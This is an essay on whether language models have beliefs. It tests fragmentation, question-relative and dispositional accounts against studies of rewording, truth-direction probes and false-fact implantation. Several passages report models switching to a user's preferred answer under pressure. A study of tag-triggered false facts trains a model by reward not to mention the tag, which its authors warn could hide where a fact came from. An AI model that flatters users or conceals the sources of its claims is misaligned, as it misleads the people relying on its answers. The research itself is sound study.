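| Did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Whether it was the Boardwalk | Say yes or no |
| Translate "At which club did Oasis play its first gig?" into French. | What the sentence is in French | Translate |
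| Play a journalist who is always wrong about Oasis. At which club did they play their first gig? | What the journalist would say | Play a part |

The first two prompts are the same question in different words, so if a model answers them differently, question-relative belief can't explain why. In the last example, the task requires a wrong answer, so giving one doesn't show that the model lacks the right answer.

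Hoek's account needs the task because he uses a decision's payoffs to identify the question it raises. For a model, we can use success at the task in place of payoffs. This treats the model as if it had a desire to succeed, which Chalmers could call a *quasi-desire*.

If we treated every prompt as a separate question, no set of answers could count against Yalcin's account. Suppose ten prompts ask, in different words, whether the number on a card is even, and a model gives a definite answer to each. If the prompts all express the same question, Yalcin's function allows only two patterns: the answers all imply that the number is even, or they all imply that it is odd. If each prompt is a separate question, the function allows all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and we could not use it to predict the tenth answer from the other nine. It would only list the model's responses, as an access table would if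 it had a row for every occasion.

We therefore have to decide which question a prompt expresses before we look at the model's answers. Some prompts are ambiguous, but we can usually tell by reading them. A prompt may also contain new information. If it includes the claim that Oasis first played somewhere else, a different answer may be a response to misleading evidence, which Schwitzgebel's last condition allows for.

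### The network, the conversation and the character

If a model names the Boardwalk in one conversation and another club in the next, we also need to know whether both answers come from the same believer. Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. Different machines may process successive messages in a thread, which *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares to different servers handling a single online shopping cart. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around a single instance, the model or its persona.

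Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar reply to the problem of instability, that each conversation might produce a separate agent. One agent might play chess and have no interest in the poetry that another writes. If so, two conversations that disagree about Oasis would be no more puzzling than two people who disagree. We would need fragmentation, question-relative belief or in-between belief only to explain changes within a single conversation.

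The trained network is a better candidate for explaining differences between fresh conversations. Its weights stay the same across conversations, and they are why the model names Paris as the capital of France in nearly all of them. The network also simultaneously has all its dispositions to respond to different prompts, just as Geraldine has hers while she works on her client's account. Each conversation is then a condition under which the network's information may be available. Companies often give a model standing instructions, so we have to keep these the same when we compare its answers.

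A conversation is a better candidate for the believer than the network is when the belief concerns something a user has just told the model, which won't carry over to the next conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by Grace Helton that could extend this to every belief. Helton holds that believers must be able to revise their beliefs in response to strong evidence, but a network's weights don't change while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn from a prompt. Their reply may support counting the activations in a conversation as beliefs, but it doesn't show that the weights store beliefs. A defender of the network could answer that the network is disposed to change its response whenever a prompt supplies the evidence, even though the next conversation will have to supply it again.

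The remaining candidate is the character the model plays. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), also by Shanahan, suggests viewing a language model as a simulator that can generate many characters. We shouldn't attribute the incompetent journalist's beliefs to the network, just as we wouldn't attribute Iago's beliefs to the actor playing him. But the helpful assistant that usually answers may be a character too. As long as a model keeps playing the assistant, it makes little difference whether we ascribe beliefs to the assistant or to the network in that role. The two ascriptions differ when a prompt assigns the model another character, which we can treat as a change of task.

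Prompts are harder to deal with when they change the character without asking for it, or lead the model to say what it expects the user to like. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that unstable answers might be evidence of lying rather than of missing beliefs. A single answer can't show whether this has happened. If a belief-like state inside the model stayed the same while the answer changed, that would be some evidence that the new wording had changed what the model said but not what it believed.

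## How do language models' answers and internal states change with framing?

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer two prompts differently even if the difference in wording has no effect. Suppose that, whatever the wording, a model has a 60% chance of correctly naming the club where Oasis first played. If we ask once in each of two wordings, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that one answer will be right and the other wrong, which would wrongly suggest that framing made a difference.

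Comparing rates is safer. With 50 answers to each wording, the two rates will often differ by about 10 percentage points by chance, so only a gap of 20 points or more deserves much attention. With 1,000 answers to each, a gap of 5 points would rarely arise by chance. Many researchers instead ask about hundreds of facts, once or a few times each. This can show that a framing changes the average, but not which individual changes the framing caused.

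Internal activations don't have this problem, because the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding errors.

### Rewording a question

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which paraphrases and formatting changes altered models' scores on standard tests enough to reorder the models' rankings. It also cites studies in which small variations in political survey questions completely changed the opinions that models expressed. We can learn little about stored facts from the survey results, because a model may have no settled political opinions.

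In one of their own experiments, Haller and colleagues asked a model whether statements were true or false. They compared the probabilities of the two replies instead of collecting answers, which avoids random choice. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement receives a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For simple statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96.

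They then altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, using Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, or machine-translating them into French or Spanish. The less a statement resembled ordinary text, the worse the model separated true from false. The altered statements are only roughly equivalent to the originals, because a typo can make a name unreadable and machine translation makes mistakes.

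Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found models more stable in a narrower case. They used sentences that illustrate Moore's paradox, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but nobody can sensibly assert. They made one such sentence from each of 200 propositions, told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely said it, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families.

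The researchers then reworded the second half of each sentence, for example to "but I don't think it is", or inserted harmless material in the middle. Models in every family accepted the altered sentences no more often than the originals. The figures average over 200 propositions and five versions of the question, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but opposite changes on individual sentences could have cancelled out.

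Changing the situation affected the models' answers much more than changing the wording. In one version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds, "but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 points when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. This version changes what Robin did, not just the framing, and someone who reads a line aloud doesn't vouch for it.

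The experiment provides less evidence about storage. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have applied a well-known rule they had learned about sentences of this kind, and most facts don't come with such a rule.

### Lists, free answers and reversed questions

A model that fails an open question may still pick the right answer from a list, as the fine-tuned model's trivia scores suggested. But Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which multiple-choice scores changed with the order of the options, even though reordering them doesn't change the question's meaning. A model that tends to choose option A will seem to know any fact whose right answer comes first, unless the experimenters shuffle the options.

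*The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund and colleagues, made the difficulty with reverse questions well known in 2023. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" To control what a model had read, Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented facts, always stating the two halves of each fact in the same order. When tested in the reverse order, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

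Calderon and colleagues found that newer models still have this difficulty, except when they can pick the answer from a list. A list lets a model turn a reverse question into several direct ones, by taking each band in turn and recalling where it first played. Thinking before answering might help in the same way, by producing candidates to check. So these results show that the weights store the fact, but not that they store it in both directions and the model just needed a reminder to get from the club to the band.

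Zheng and colleagues found a mismatch between models' answers to two other questions. Suppose a speaker has evidence that it is raining but believes that it isn't. When asked what they could say in that situation, the models would say only that it wasn't raining. But when asked who might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", they included this kind of speaker. Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more common. One answer is about what the model would say and the other is about someone else, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that the models didn't infer what a speaker might mean from what they themselves would say.

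### Pressure from a user or a role

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, first on their own and then with the user's preferred answer and an invented biography claiming relevant expertise. They paired each case where the model switched to the user's answer with a case that had the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, and where the model kept its original answer.

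Ying and colleagues call the switches "sycophantic lying". That may be too strong, because a mathematician's opinion is some evidence about a mathematical question, and a model that switches might just be deferring to an expert. Some switches may also be due to chance, since a model that is undecided between two answers will sometimes change its answer without any pressure. The researchers selected cases by whether the model had switched, so their collection doesn't show how often pressure works, but they can use it to compare the model's activations when it switches and when it doesn't.

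A longer conversation can have a much larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B scripts of earlier conversations as if it had taken part in them, then asked it yes-or-no questions. In one script, the user announces that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In another, the model discusses its own consciousness. In a third, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The model answered this proportion of the questions correctly:

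| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness script | Chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The opposite-day result is unsurprising because the user changed the task by asking for wrong answers. In the other two scripts, nobody asks for wrong answers, yet accuracy falls sharply on questions about the conversation's topic and only slightly on questions about general facts. We would expect random variation to affect the general questions too.

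For questions about consciousness, "correct" means the answer the researchers counted as factual, such as that the model has no subjective experiences. That answer is disputable, which is partly why they added the chakras script. They tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how many ordinary conversations would have such an effect. The model's weights didn't change, so it can't have lost stored information. The script changed which information the model used, or the part it was playing.

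### How a probe reads a direction

To see what changes inside a model, researchers often look for a *truth direction*. They first run the model on statements they know to be true or false. The model computes its activations in a series of stages called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Researchers usually take these numbers at the last token, where the model has been able to combine information from the whole statement, and treat them as the coordinates of a point.

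If the points for true statements mostly lie on one side and those for false statements on the other, a line from the false side to the true side gives a direction. A common kind of probe finds such a direction by adjusting one weight for each coordinate until its predictions match the known answers as closely as possible. For a new statement, it then computes

p = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training statements and w is the list of the probe's weights. The dot means that we multiply matching numbers and add up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

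Imagine a model with only two activations and a probe with weights w = (2, −1). Suppose that after we subtract the average, a true statement has activations (1.5, 0.5) and a false one has (−1, 0.4). Their weighted sums are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and −2 − 0.4 = −2.4, so the probe gives them probabilities of being true of about 92% and 8%.

Now suppose we put a question in front of both statements and their activations change to (0.5, 1.5) and (0.4, −1). The totals become −0.5 and 1.8, and the same probe gives the true statement 38% and the false one 86%, so it is now wrong about both. But the second activation still separates them, so a new probe could tell them apart. When a probe fails in a new framing, the information may be missing from the activations, or it may lie along a different direction.

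Even a successful probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

### When the preceding text changes

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how earlier sentences move a claim along a truth direction in two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo 7B. In one test, the model reads that New York is in the northern hemisphere, then a claim that New York's shortest day is in June. The first sentence counts against the claim, so a probe should give the claim a lower probability.

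The probes did respond in this way. For Llama 2 7B, one probe gave claims an average probability of 50% on their own, 78% after a supporting sentence and 24% after a contradicting one, even though Schouten and colleagues had trained it on claims without any preceding text. But irrelevant text also had a large effect. On average, an unrelated sentence moved the probability about 0.9 times as far as a relevant one, and random characters moved it slightly further than a relevant sentence did. A probe trained on claims with relevant sentences before them was steadier, but an unrelated sentence still had more than half the effect of a relevant one.

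In another experiment, they shifted the activations for the first sentence from the true side towards the false side. The claims that followed from that sentence became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and the claims it contradicted became more probable. So in these models, one statement's position along the direction partly determines the next one's. They measured this effect with the same direction rather than with the model's answers, so it is evidence about the model's internal processing and not directly about its behaviour.

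### Do truth directions carry over to new framings?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, asked whether the truth direction itself stays the same. They trained one probe on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost at right angles. When they reworded the question, for example to ask whether a statement was true or false, the directions were very similar to each other.

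But two directions almost at right angles can be more similar than you would expect from the angle between them. Activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and differences in the low-variance dimensions can hide a similarity in the high-variance ones. Ying and colleagues compared ways of predicting whether a probe trained on one set of statements would work on another. The ordinary angle accounted for 56% of the variation in performance, while a measure that gives more weight to the high-variance dimensions accounted for 98%.

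Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer directly by applying the probes for bare statements to activations from the question prompts. For simple facts, performance dropped sharply at some layers but not others. It dropped consistently for statements that required counting, such as ones about how many of five cities are in Germany. They didn't study the models' answers, so we don't know whether the answers changed with the directions.

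The choice of layer can also create an apparent disagreement. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might conclude that the model had separate views about affirmative and negative sentences, when it hadn't finished processing them.

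Changes of format have mixed effects. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which were trained on simple statements, transferred well to simple logical combinations of statements but less well to harder question-answering tests. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes probes that worked on short conversations ending in a lie but did very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation helped considerably. This suggests that some of the information was recoverable, but that at the end of a long conversation the model doesn't necessarily represent whether a statement made several messages earlier was true.

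Haller and colleagues' work on typos and odd word order distinguishes a loss of information about truth from a change in the direction that represents it. They trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so the probes had a chance to find any new direction. Across ten models, true and false statements still became harder to tell apart as the text grew stranger, even when the statements were based on questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary format. In the main test on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own true-or-false judgments got worse faster than the probes' did, which suggests that it didn't use all the information in its activations.

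This doesn't show that the knowledge itself is fragile, because a statement full of typos may keep the model from retrieving a fact that is still in its weights.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing, at telling cases where Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer under pressure from the user from cases where it kept its answer. A probe trained on all the data together, including these cases, did well on everything. So at least one direction worked for every kind of case, even though training on a single kind hadn't produced it.

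Training a model to act as an assistant seems to make it represent these cases less similarly. Probes trained on several kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the switches in Llama 70B before that training and 0.62 after it. But the direction shared by all the cases may not guide the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along it, the model became slightly worse at favouring correct answers, but it became better when they pushed along directions specific to one kind of truth.

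Lampinen and colleagues tried to find a direction that would still separate true from false answers when the model's role changed. They trained their probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day script, so that it couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the situation called for. They then applied it to the words "yes" and "no" after each question and subtracted the score for the false answer from the score for the true one. A positive difference means the true answer lies further towards the true end of the direction than the false one.

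During the scripts about consciousness and chakras, this difference stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the difference went back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Stories had much less effect, and the readings hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The reversal was weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, and there was little change in one with 4 billion.

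Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs. The argument between the two copies supports this view, since the probe's readings changed back as soon as the role did. But the probe might have tracked what the current character would say, which usually matches the truth when the character is a helpful assistant. If so, the reversal doesn't show that the model came to represent chakras differently. Either way, a reading of "true" may mean something different at the end of a conversation than it did at the start.

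### Teaching a model something false

Nobody knows exactly what a model has read about Oasis, but researchers who implant a new fact control what the model learns about it and can see where it turns up. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were obviously false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were false but plausible-looking technical claims, or false reports of recent events.

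Their most successful method was *synthetic document finetuning*. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt that stated the fact and with direct editing of the model's weights.

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The true temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied the false fact, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The temperature affects each task, although the researchers didn't ask for it. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers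 left out responses that didn't clearly fit either.

Both the documents and the prompt affected how the model handled such tasks, but their effects differed when someone challenged the fact. Models with the prompt often gave it up, while models trained on the documents usually kept it, even after four rounds of debate with another model or a warning that their training had included something false. Asking a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to think for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made little difference. Models held the most obviously false facts less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

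This is a clear example of a fact that guides a model in some tasks but not others. The original law was presumably still in the weights, since the training documents wouldn't have taught the model that the new law was wrong. Whether training erased the old cake temperature or just made it less likely to come up is harder to tell. In one reasoning trace, the Qwen model described 350°F as common advice before settling on 450°F, so at least some of the old information remained.

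The internal evidence depended on the kind of probe. Standard truth probes usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had been trained on documents or given a prompt. Since the two methods led to such different behaviour under challenge, we can't use these readings to judge how firmly a model will hold to a fact.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that could separate the false facts from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on these and other statements, keeping one topic back for testing. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't show that the model rejected it, because the probe may have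 picked up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Edits that change one answer

The third method that Slocum and colleagues tried, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly. Each edit specifies a subject, a property of it, and a new value for that property, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Because their false facts came with much supporting detail, they split each description into single claims and turned every claim into an edit.

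These edits often changed only one aspect or consequence of a fact, so the model might give the new answer to one question but still rely on the old fact in related tasks. This suggests that the model doesn't look up a single record of the cake temperature whenever the temperature is relevant. If it did, changing that record should also have changed the code for the oven and the advice to the bakery.

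Another possibility is that the results partly reflect a poor fit between the method and the task, because methods of this kind are designed for isolated facts and the researchers had to adapt AlphaEdit to handle longer descriptions. An edit can also change the words a model produces after a particular phrase without changing whatever the model uses to reason about baking. Either way, a changed answer to one question is poor evidence that the model has learned a new fact.

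### A false fact that depends on a tag

Training on documents takes a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag at the start of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested it on false facts it had not seen in training.

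A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in its answer or reasoning. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. A steady rise this large is unlikely to be random variation, but the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model succeeded less often on false facts from other collections.

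The trained model also used the facts indirectly. According to one tag, New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One test question was how far above sea level Canada's capital is. On estimates like this and questions about consequences, the model did almost as well as models trained separately on each fact, except when the fact concerned an event after its original training data ended. It did worse on practical tasks, where it was more likely to mention the tag.

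The model was also easier to talk out of a false fact than models trained separately on each fact. Sutradhar and Roger tested this in 200 conversations, eight for each of 25 facts, in which a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite.

They translated activations from the middle layers into the words those activations made more likely, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced far more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the trained model, it produced about as few as a true fact did. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally representing the fact as false while answering as if it were true. But the researchers had fitted their translation method to the original model, so part of the drop might have occurred because training moved this information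 to where the method couldn't read it.

In some versions, they also used rewards to train the model not to mention the tag. They warn that this could stop the model from mentioning where a fact came from without changing how it treats the fact. The success rates of those versions are harder to interpret because the model was trained on part of what the test measures.

The effect of the tag itself is easier to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger chose a gentle training setting under which the model accepted a false fact when it appeared in the tag, but was no more likely than before training to accept it without the tag. With stronger settings, the model began to accept the training facts even without the tag. Under the gentle setting, the same weights can therefore produce either the false answer or the original one, depending on a short piece of text at the start of the prompt. Training may have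 taught the model a general habit of relying on whatever is in the tag, since the test facts were new to it.

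## What observations would decide between the three accounts?

All three accounts can describe a model that accepts a false fact only when a tag in the prompt states it, like the one Sutradhar and Roger trained. On a fragmentation account, the tag is one of the conditions in the model's access table. On a question-relative account, the tag gives the model new information about the question. On a dispositional account, the model is in between believing the false fact and not believing it. One changed answer therefore doesn't decide between the accounts, but they differ about which other answers should change with it.

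### What each account predicts

If belief is relative to a question, answers should vary with the question and stay the same across different framings of it. If belief is divided into fragments, answers should vary with the framing, and a cue that brings a different fragment into use should change many answers together. The account of belief as a dispositional profile is compatible with any pattern of answers and provides a way to describe it.

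| Test | Question-relative belief alone | Fragments | Dispositional profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reword a question without changing its possible answers | No change | A change only if the new wording brings a different fragment into use | Any result; changes count against full belief |
| 2. Put the same cue before several unrelated questions | No change, if the cue carries no information about them | Answers from the same fragment change together | Any result; the description lists the cues that matter |
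| 3. Ask about a whole and its part (date and month) | Hoek: the answers agree. Yalcin (2018): they may conflict | The answers agree if both come from the same fragment | Any result; conflicts count against full belief |
| 4. Teach a fact in one framing and test it in others | The fact reaches every framing of the same question, but perhaps not other questions | The fact reaches other questions in the same framing, but perhaps not other framings | Any result; the wider the spread, the closer to full belief |
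| 5. Change an internal state that serves one framing | No prediction | Storage claim: other framings change only if they share the store. Modelling claim: no prediction | No prediction |

The word "alone" in the second column means that the column gives the predictions of question-relative belief with no further explanation added. Kipper and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's choices depend on the phrasing of a question or the order of the options. A defender of question-relative belief can accept such effects and explain them by something other than the question.

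### Test 1: equivalent rewordings

To run this test, we write about ten versions of each question and ask someone who hasn't seen the model's answers to check that all ten have the same possible answers. We then give the model each version in a new conversation. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes scoring the model by the share of versions that receive the most common answer. If the model answers "the Boardwalk" to seven of the ten versions, the score is 0.7.

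For this score, the model always produces its most probable next token, which removes random variation. But a rewording that lowers the probability of "the Boardwalk" from 51% to 49% could change the answer. It is safer to also compare the probabilities, or how often each answer appears across many samples.

It also matters whether rewording a question makes the answers worse or better. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across rewordings, and separately counts how often a right answer becomes wrong and how often a wrong one becomes right. Either change would count against question-relative belief alone. But if nearly all the changes are for the worse, the rewordings may be harder to read, or the model may have memorised the original question from its training data.

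According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models on average gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of benchmark questions when the wording changed. Question-relative belief can't explain these cases unless some of the rewordings changed the question.

A rewording may contain a hint, or it may move the emphasis and so change which question the sentence answers. Hoek points out that "*dreamt* ends in 'mt'" answers the question of which words end in "mt", while "dreamt ends in *'mt'*" answers the question of how "dreamt" ends. So whoever checks the rewordings has to look for changes of emphasis as well as meaning.

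The rest of the conversation also has to stay the same. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to accept false corrections and then asked the original questions again. In the main comparison, a Llama model with 3 billion weights answered correctly in 8% of cases when the conversation continued and 89% when a new one began. But the wording of the final question also differed, so they tested the two effects separately. For this model, the earlier conversation mattered much more than the wording. With the same final question, it gave 16 correct answers out of 46 after the full conversation and 42 out of 46 after a neutral one. When they asked the question straight after the model had accepted a false answer, it gave 24 correct answers out of 47 with one wording and 29 with another, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

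Dutta and colleagues used only facts that a model had stated correctly in two wordings before the pressure began. For the Llama model, that left 313 of 1,500 questions. This was sensible for studying pressure, but it would bias Test 1 because it removes the facts for which the model's answer is most likely to change with the wording.

If no answers change, this supports question-relative belief but says little against fragments, since all ten wordings may bring the same fragment into use.

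### Test 2: unrelated questions under one cue

For this test we need unrelated facts, and cues that carry no information about them, such as an opening sentence about the weather. A single cue isn't enough, because some answers will change under it and others won't, and we could always say that the ones that changed belong to a fragment. With 20 cues, we can check whether the same answers change together each time. If a model fails to give both Einstein's year of birth and the name of Tom Cruise's mother under cues 3, 8 and 11, but gives both under all the others, the two facts behave as if they shared a fragment.

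Many scores would also fall together if a cue made every question harder, or if it changed the task or the character the model is playing, as the scripts about opposite day and chakras probably did. Recording what kind of mistake the model makes is one safeguard. Dutta and colleagues collected 126 answers from models that had accepted a false correction and still had the whole conversation in context. Of these, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 declined or hedged, and two gave some other answer. A model that used a conflicting fragment, as Lewis did in Princeton, should repeat a definite false answer. A model with nothing relevant available, like Jack when he tries to name the person in 23-H, should hedge or guess. If we score all of these responses as wrong, we can't tell a conflicting fragment from a missing one.

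Some existing results come close to this test. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted facts they had learned in training. Both the phrasing of the question and unrelated prose could substantially change how much a model relied on its memory. Such cues might affect many facts together. But a model's average reliance on memory could also change because it followed the prompt on different facts each time, so we would have to compare individual facts across cues.

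Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,742 facts, asking either directly or within a short scenario. In one scenario, someone with an invented name travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, and the model has to say which official language to use. Models generally did worse with the scenarios. The drop was largest for native languages, capitals and company headquarters, and small for continents.

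The scenario therefore didn't switch all of the models' knowledge on or off together. The models might have a separate fragment for each kind of fact, but there are simpler explanations. There are only a few continents to choose from, and the scenario requires the model to work out which country the traveller is in before it can recall the language. In two of the three model families, the larger models lost less accuracy, which would make sense if they were better at working out the country.

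### Test 3: the date and the month

Suppose we ask a language model "On what date was Einstein born?" and "In what month was Einstein born?" in separate conversations with the same framing. Hoek's account requires the model's views on the two questions to match, but Yalcin's 2018 account doesn't. Fragmentation theorists who have said beforehand that the framing determines the fragment should also expect a match, because a fragment that contains the date also contains the month.

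We shouldn't count a guess as a belief. Suppose a model knows only the year, and invents a day and month whenever someone asks for the full date. It may answer "3 May 1879" to one question and "July" to another, but these answers don't show that it has conflicting beliefs about the month.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, developed a method that would help. To train models to give less precise answers when unsure, they first measured how precisely each model could answer. They sampled 20 answers to each question about a date, used a program to work out the month, year, decade and century each answer implied, and kept the most precise value that at least 16 answers shared. In their illustration, the sampled dates for Einstein's birth disagree about the day and month but all fall in 1879. By this method, the model's view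 on the date is only the partial answer that he was born in 1879. Hoek's account then requires the model to give 1879 when asked for the year, but implies nothing about its answer when asked for the month.

In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 2,003 facts that held for a limited period. They checked, for example, whether a model gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability as the answer to "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than to the same question about 1998. They did the same with months and exact dates. A model counted as knowing a fact at one level of precision if it gave the answer a higher probability for the correct time in every comparison at that level. Even for the five most robust of the 18 models, knowledge at one level failed to carry over to another in 38% of cases. Explaining how days, months and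 years fit together before asking the questions reduced this only to 32%.

Someone who was president throughout 2011 was president on 15 November 2011, so these failures are a problem for any account on which the model draws both answers from one closed body of information. But requiring a perfect score exaggerates the failures, because a model that gets every comparison right for years and one out of dozens wrong for exact dates counts as failing to carry the fact over. The questions also aren't quite related as whole and part in Hoek's sense, since in a year when the presidency changes hands, a list of that year's presidents doesn't settle who held office on a given day. And the models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are now old.

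### Test 4: teaching a fact in one framing

Suppose we train a model on emails in which people ask when a fictional café opened and receive the answer 1962. We then test it in two ways. We ask the same question outside an email, and we ask new questions inside emails, such as whether the café is older than one that opened in 1970. The first test changes only the framing and the second only the question, so the combined result separates the accounts:

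| | Same question works outside emails | Same question fails outside emails |
|---|---|---|
| **New questions work inside emails** | The fact is generally available | Fits fragments |
| **New questions fail inside emails** | Fits question-relative belief | The model has learned one response to one kind of prompt |

The gravity example from Slocum and colleagues doesn't separate the two accounts. Their model relied on the false law when solving physics problems but not when looking for errors in a text. The task and the question both differ between these cases, so either account can explain the result.

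Before training, we have to test whether the model already leans towards the false fact. Slocum and colleagues found that their original model often sided with false versions of events that happened after its training data ended. They had chosen newsworthy and therefore surprising events, so the false versions, in which those events hadn't happened, seemed more plausible. If they hadn't tested the original model, they might have attributed beliefs to the training that the model would have expressed anyway.

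Training can also make a model bring up a fact in reply to unrelated questions. This happened with the false fact in Slocum and colleagues' experiments unless they mixed ordinary web pages into the training and marked the synthetic documents with a prefix. If the model mentioned the café whatever the question, its success in a new framing would be weak evidence.

Training a model on a false fact may also make it more likely to accept false things in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and ones invented for the test, such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling the real things from the fictional ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of that ability. A test of the café should therefore include questions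 about other invented places that did not appear in the training data.

### Test 5: changing an internal state

One test is to find a direction in the model's activations that affects its answers in one framing, push the activations along it, and measure the effect in other framings. If each framing has its own store of beliefs, the push should mostly change answers in the framing where we found the direction. If the framings share a store, it should change answers in the others too.

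We need to decide in advance what counts as the same internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein give a strict rule. If a model represents truth along one line for several subjects, but "true" lies at opposite ends for different subjects, they count this as two ways of storing truth. Without a rule like that, a researcher could interpret a reversed effect as evidence for either a shared store or separate ones.

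*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The prompt states three facts about six people, such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank." By editing the model's activations, the researchers made it answer as if the question were about a different one of the three facts. They did this for five relations, including loving, trusting and paying. An edit calculated from the other four relations worked nearly as well as one calculated from the relation itself, within four percentage points. So the model seems to select a fact in much the same way whatever the fact is about. But a model may select facts from its weights differently from facts in the prompt.

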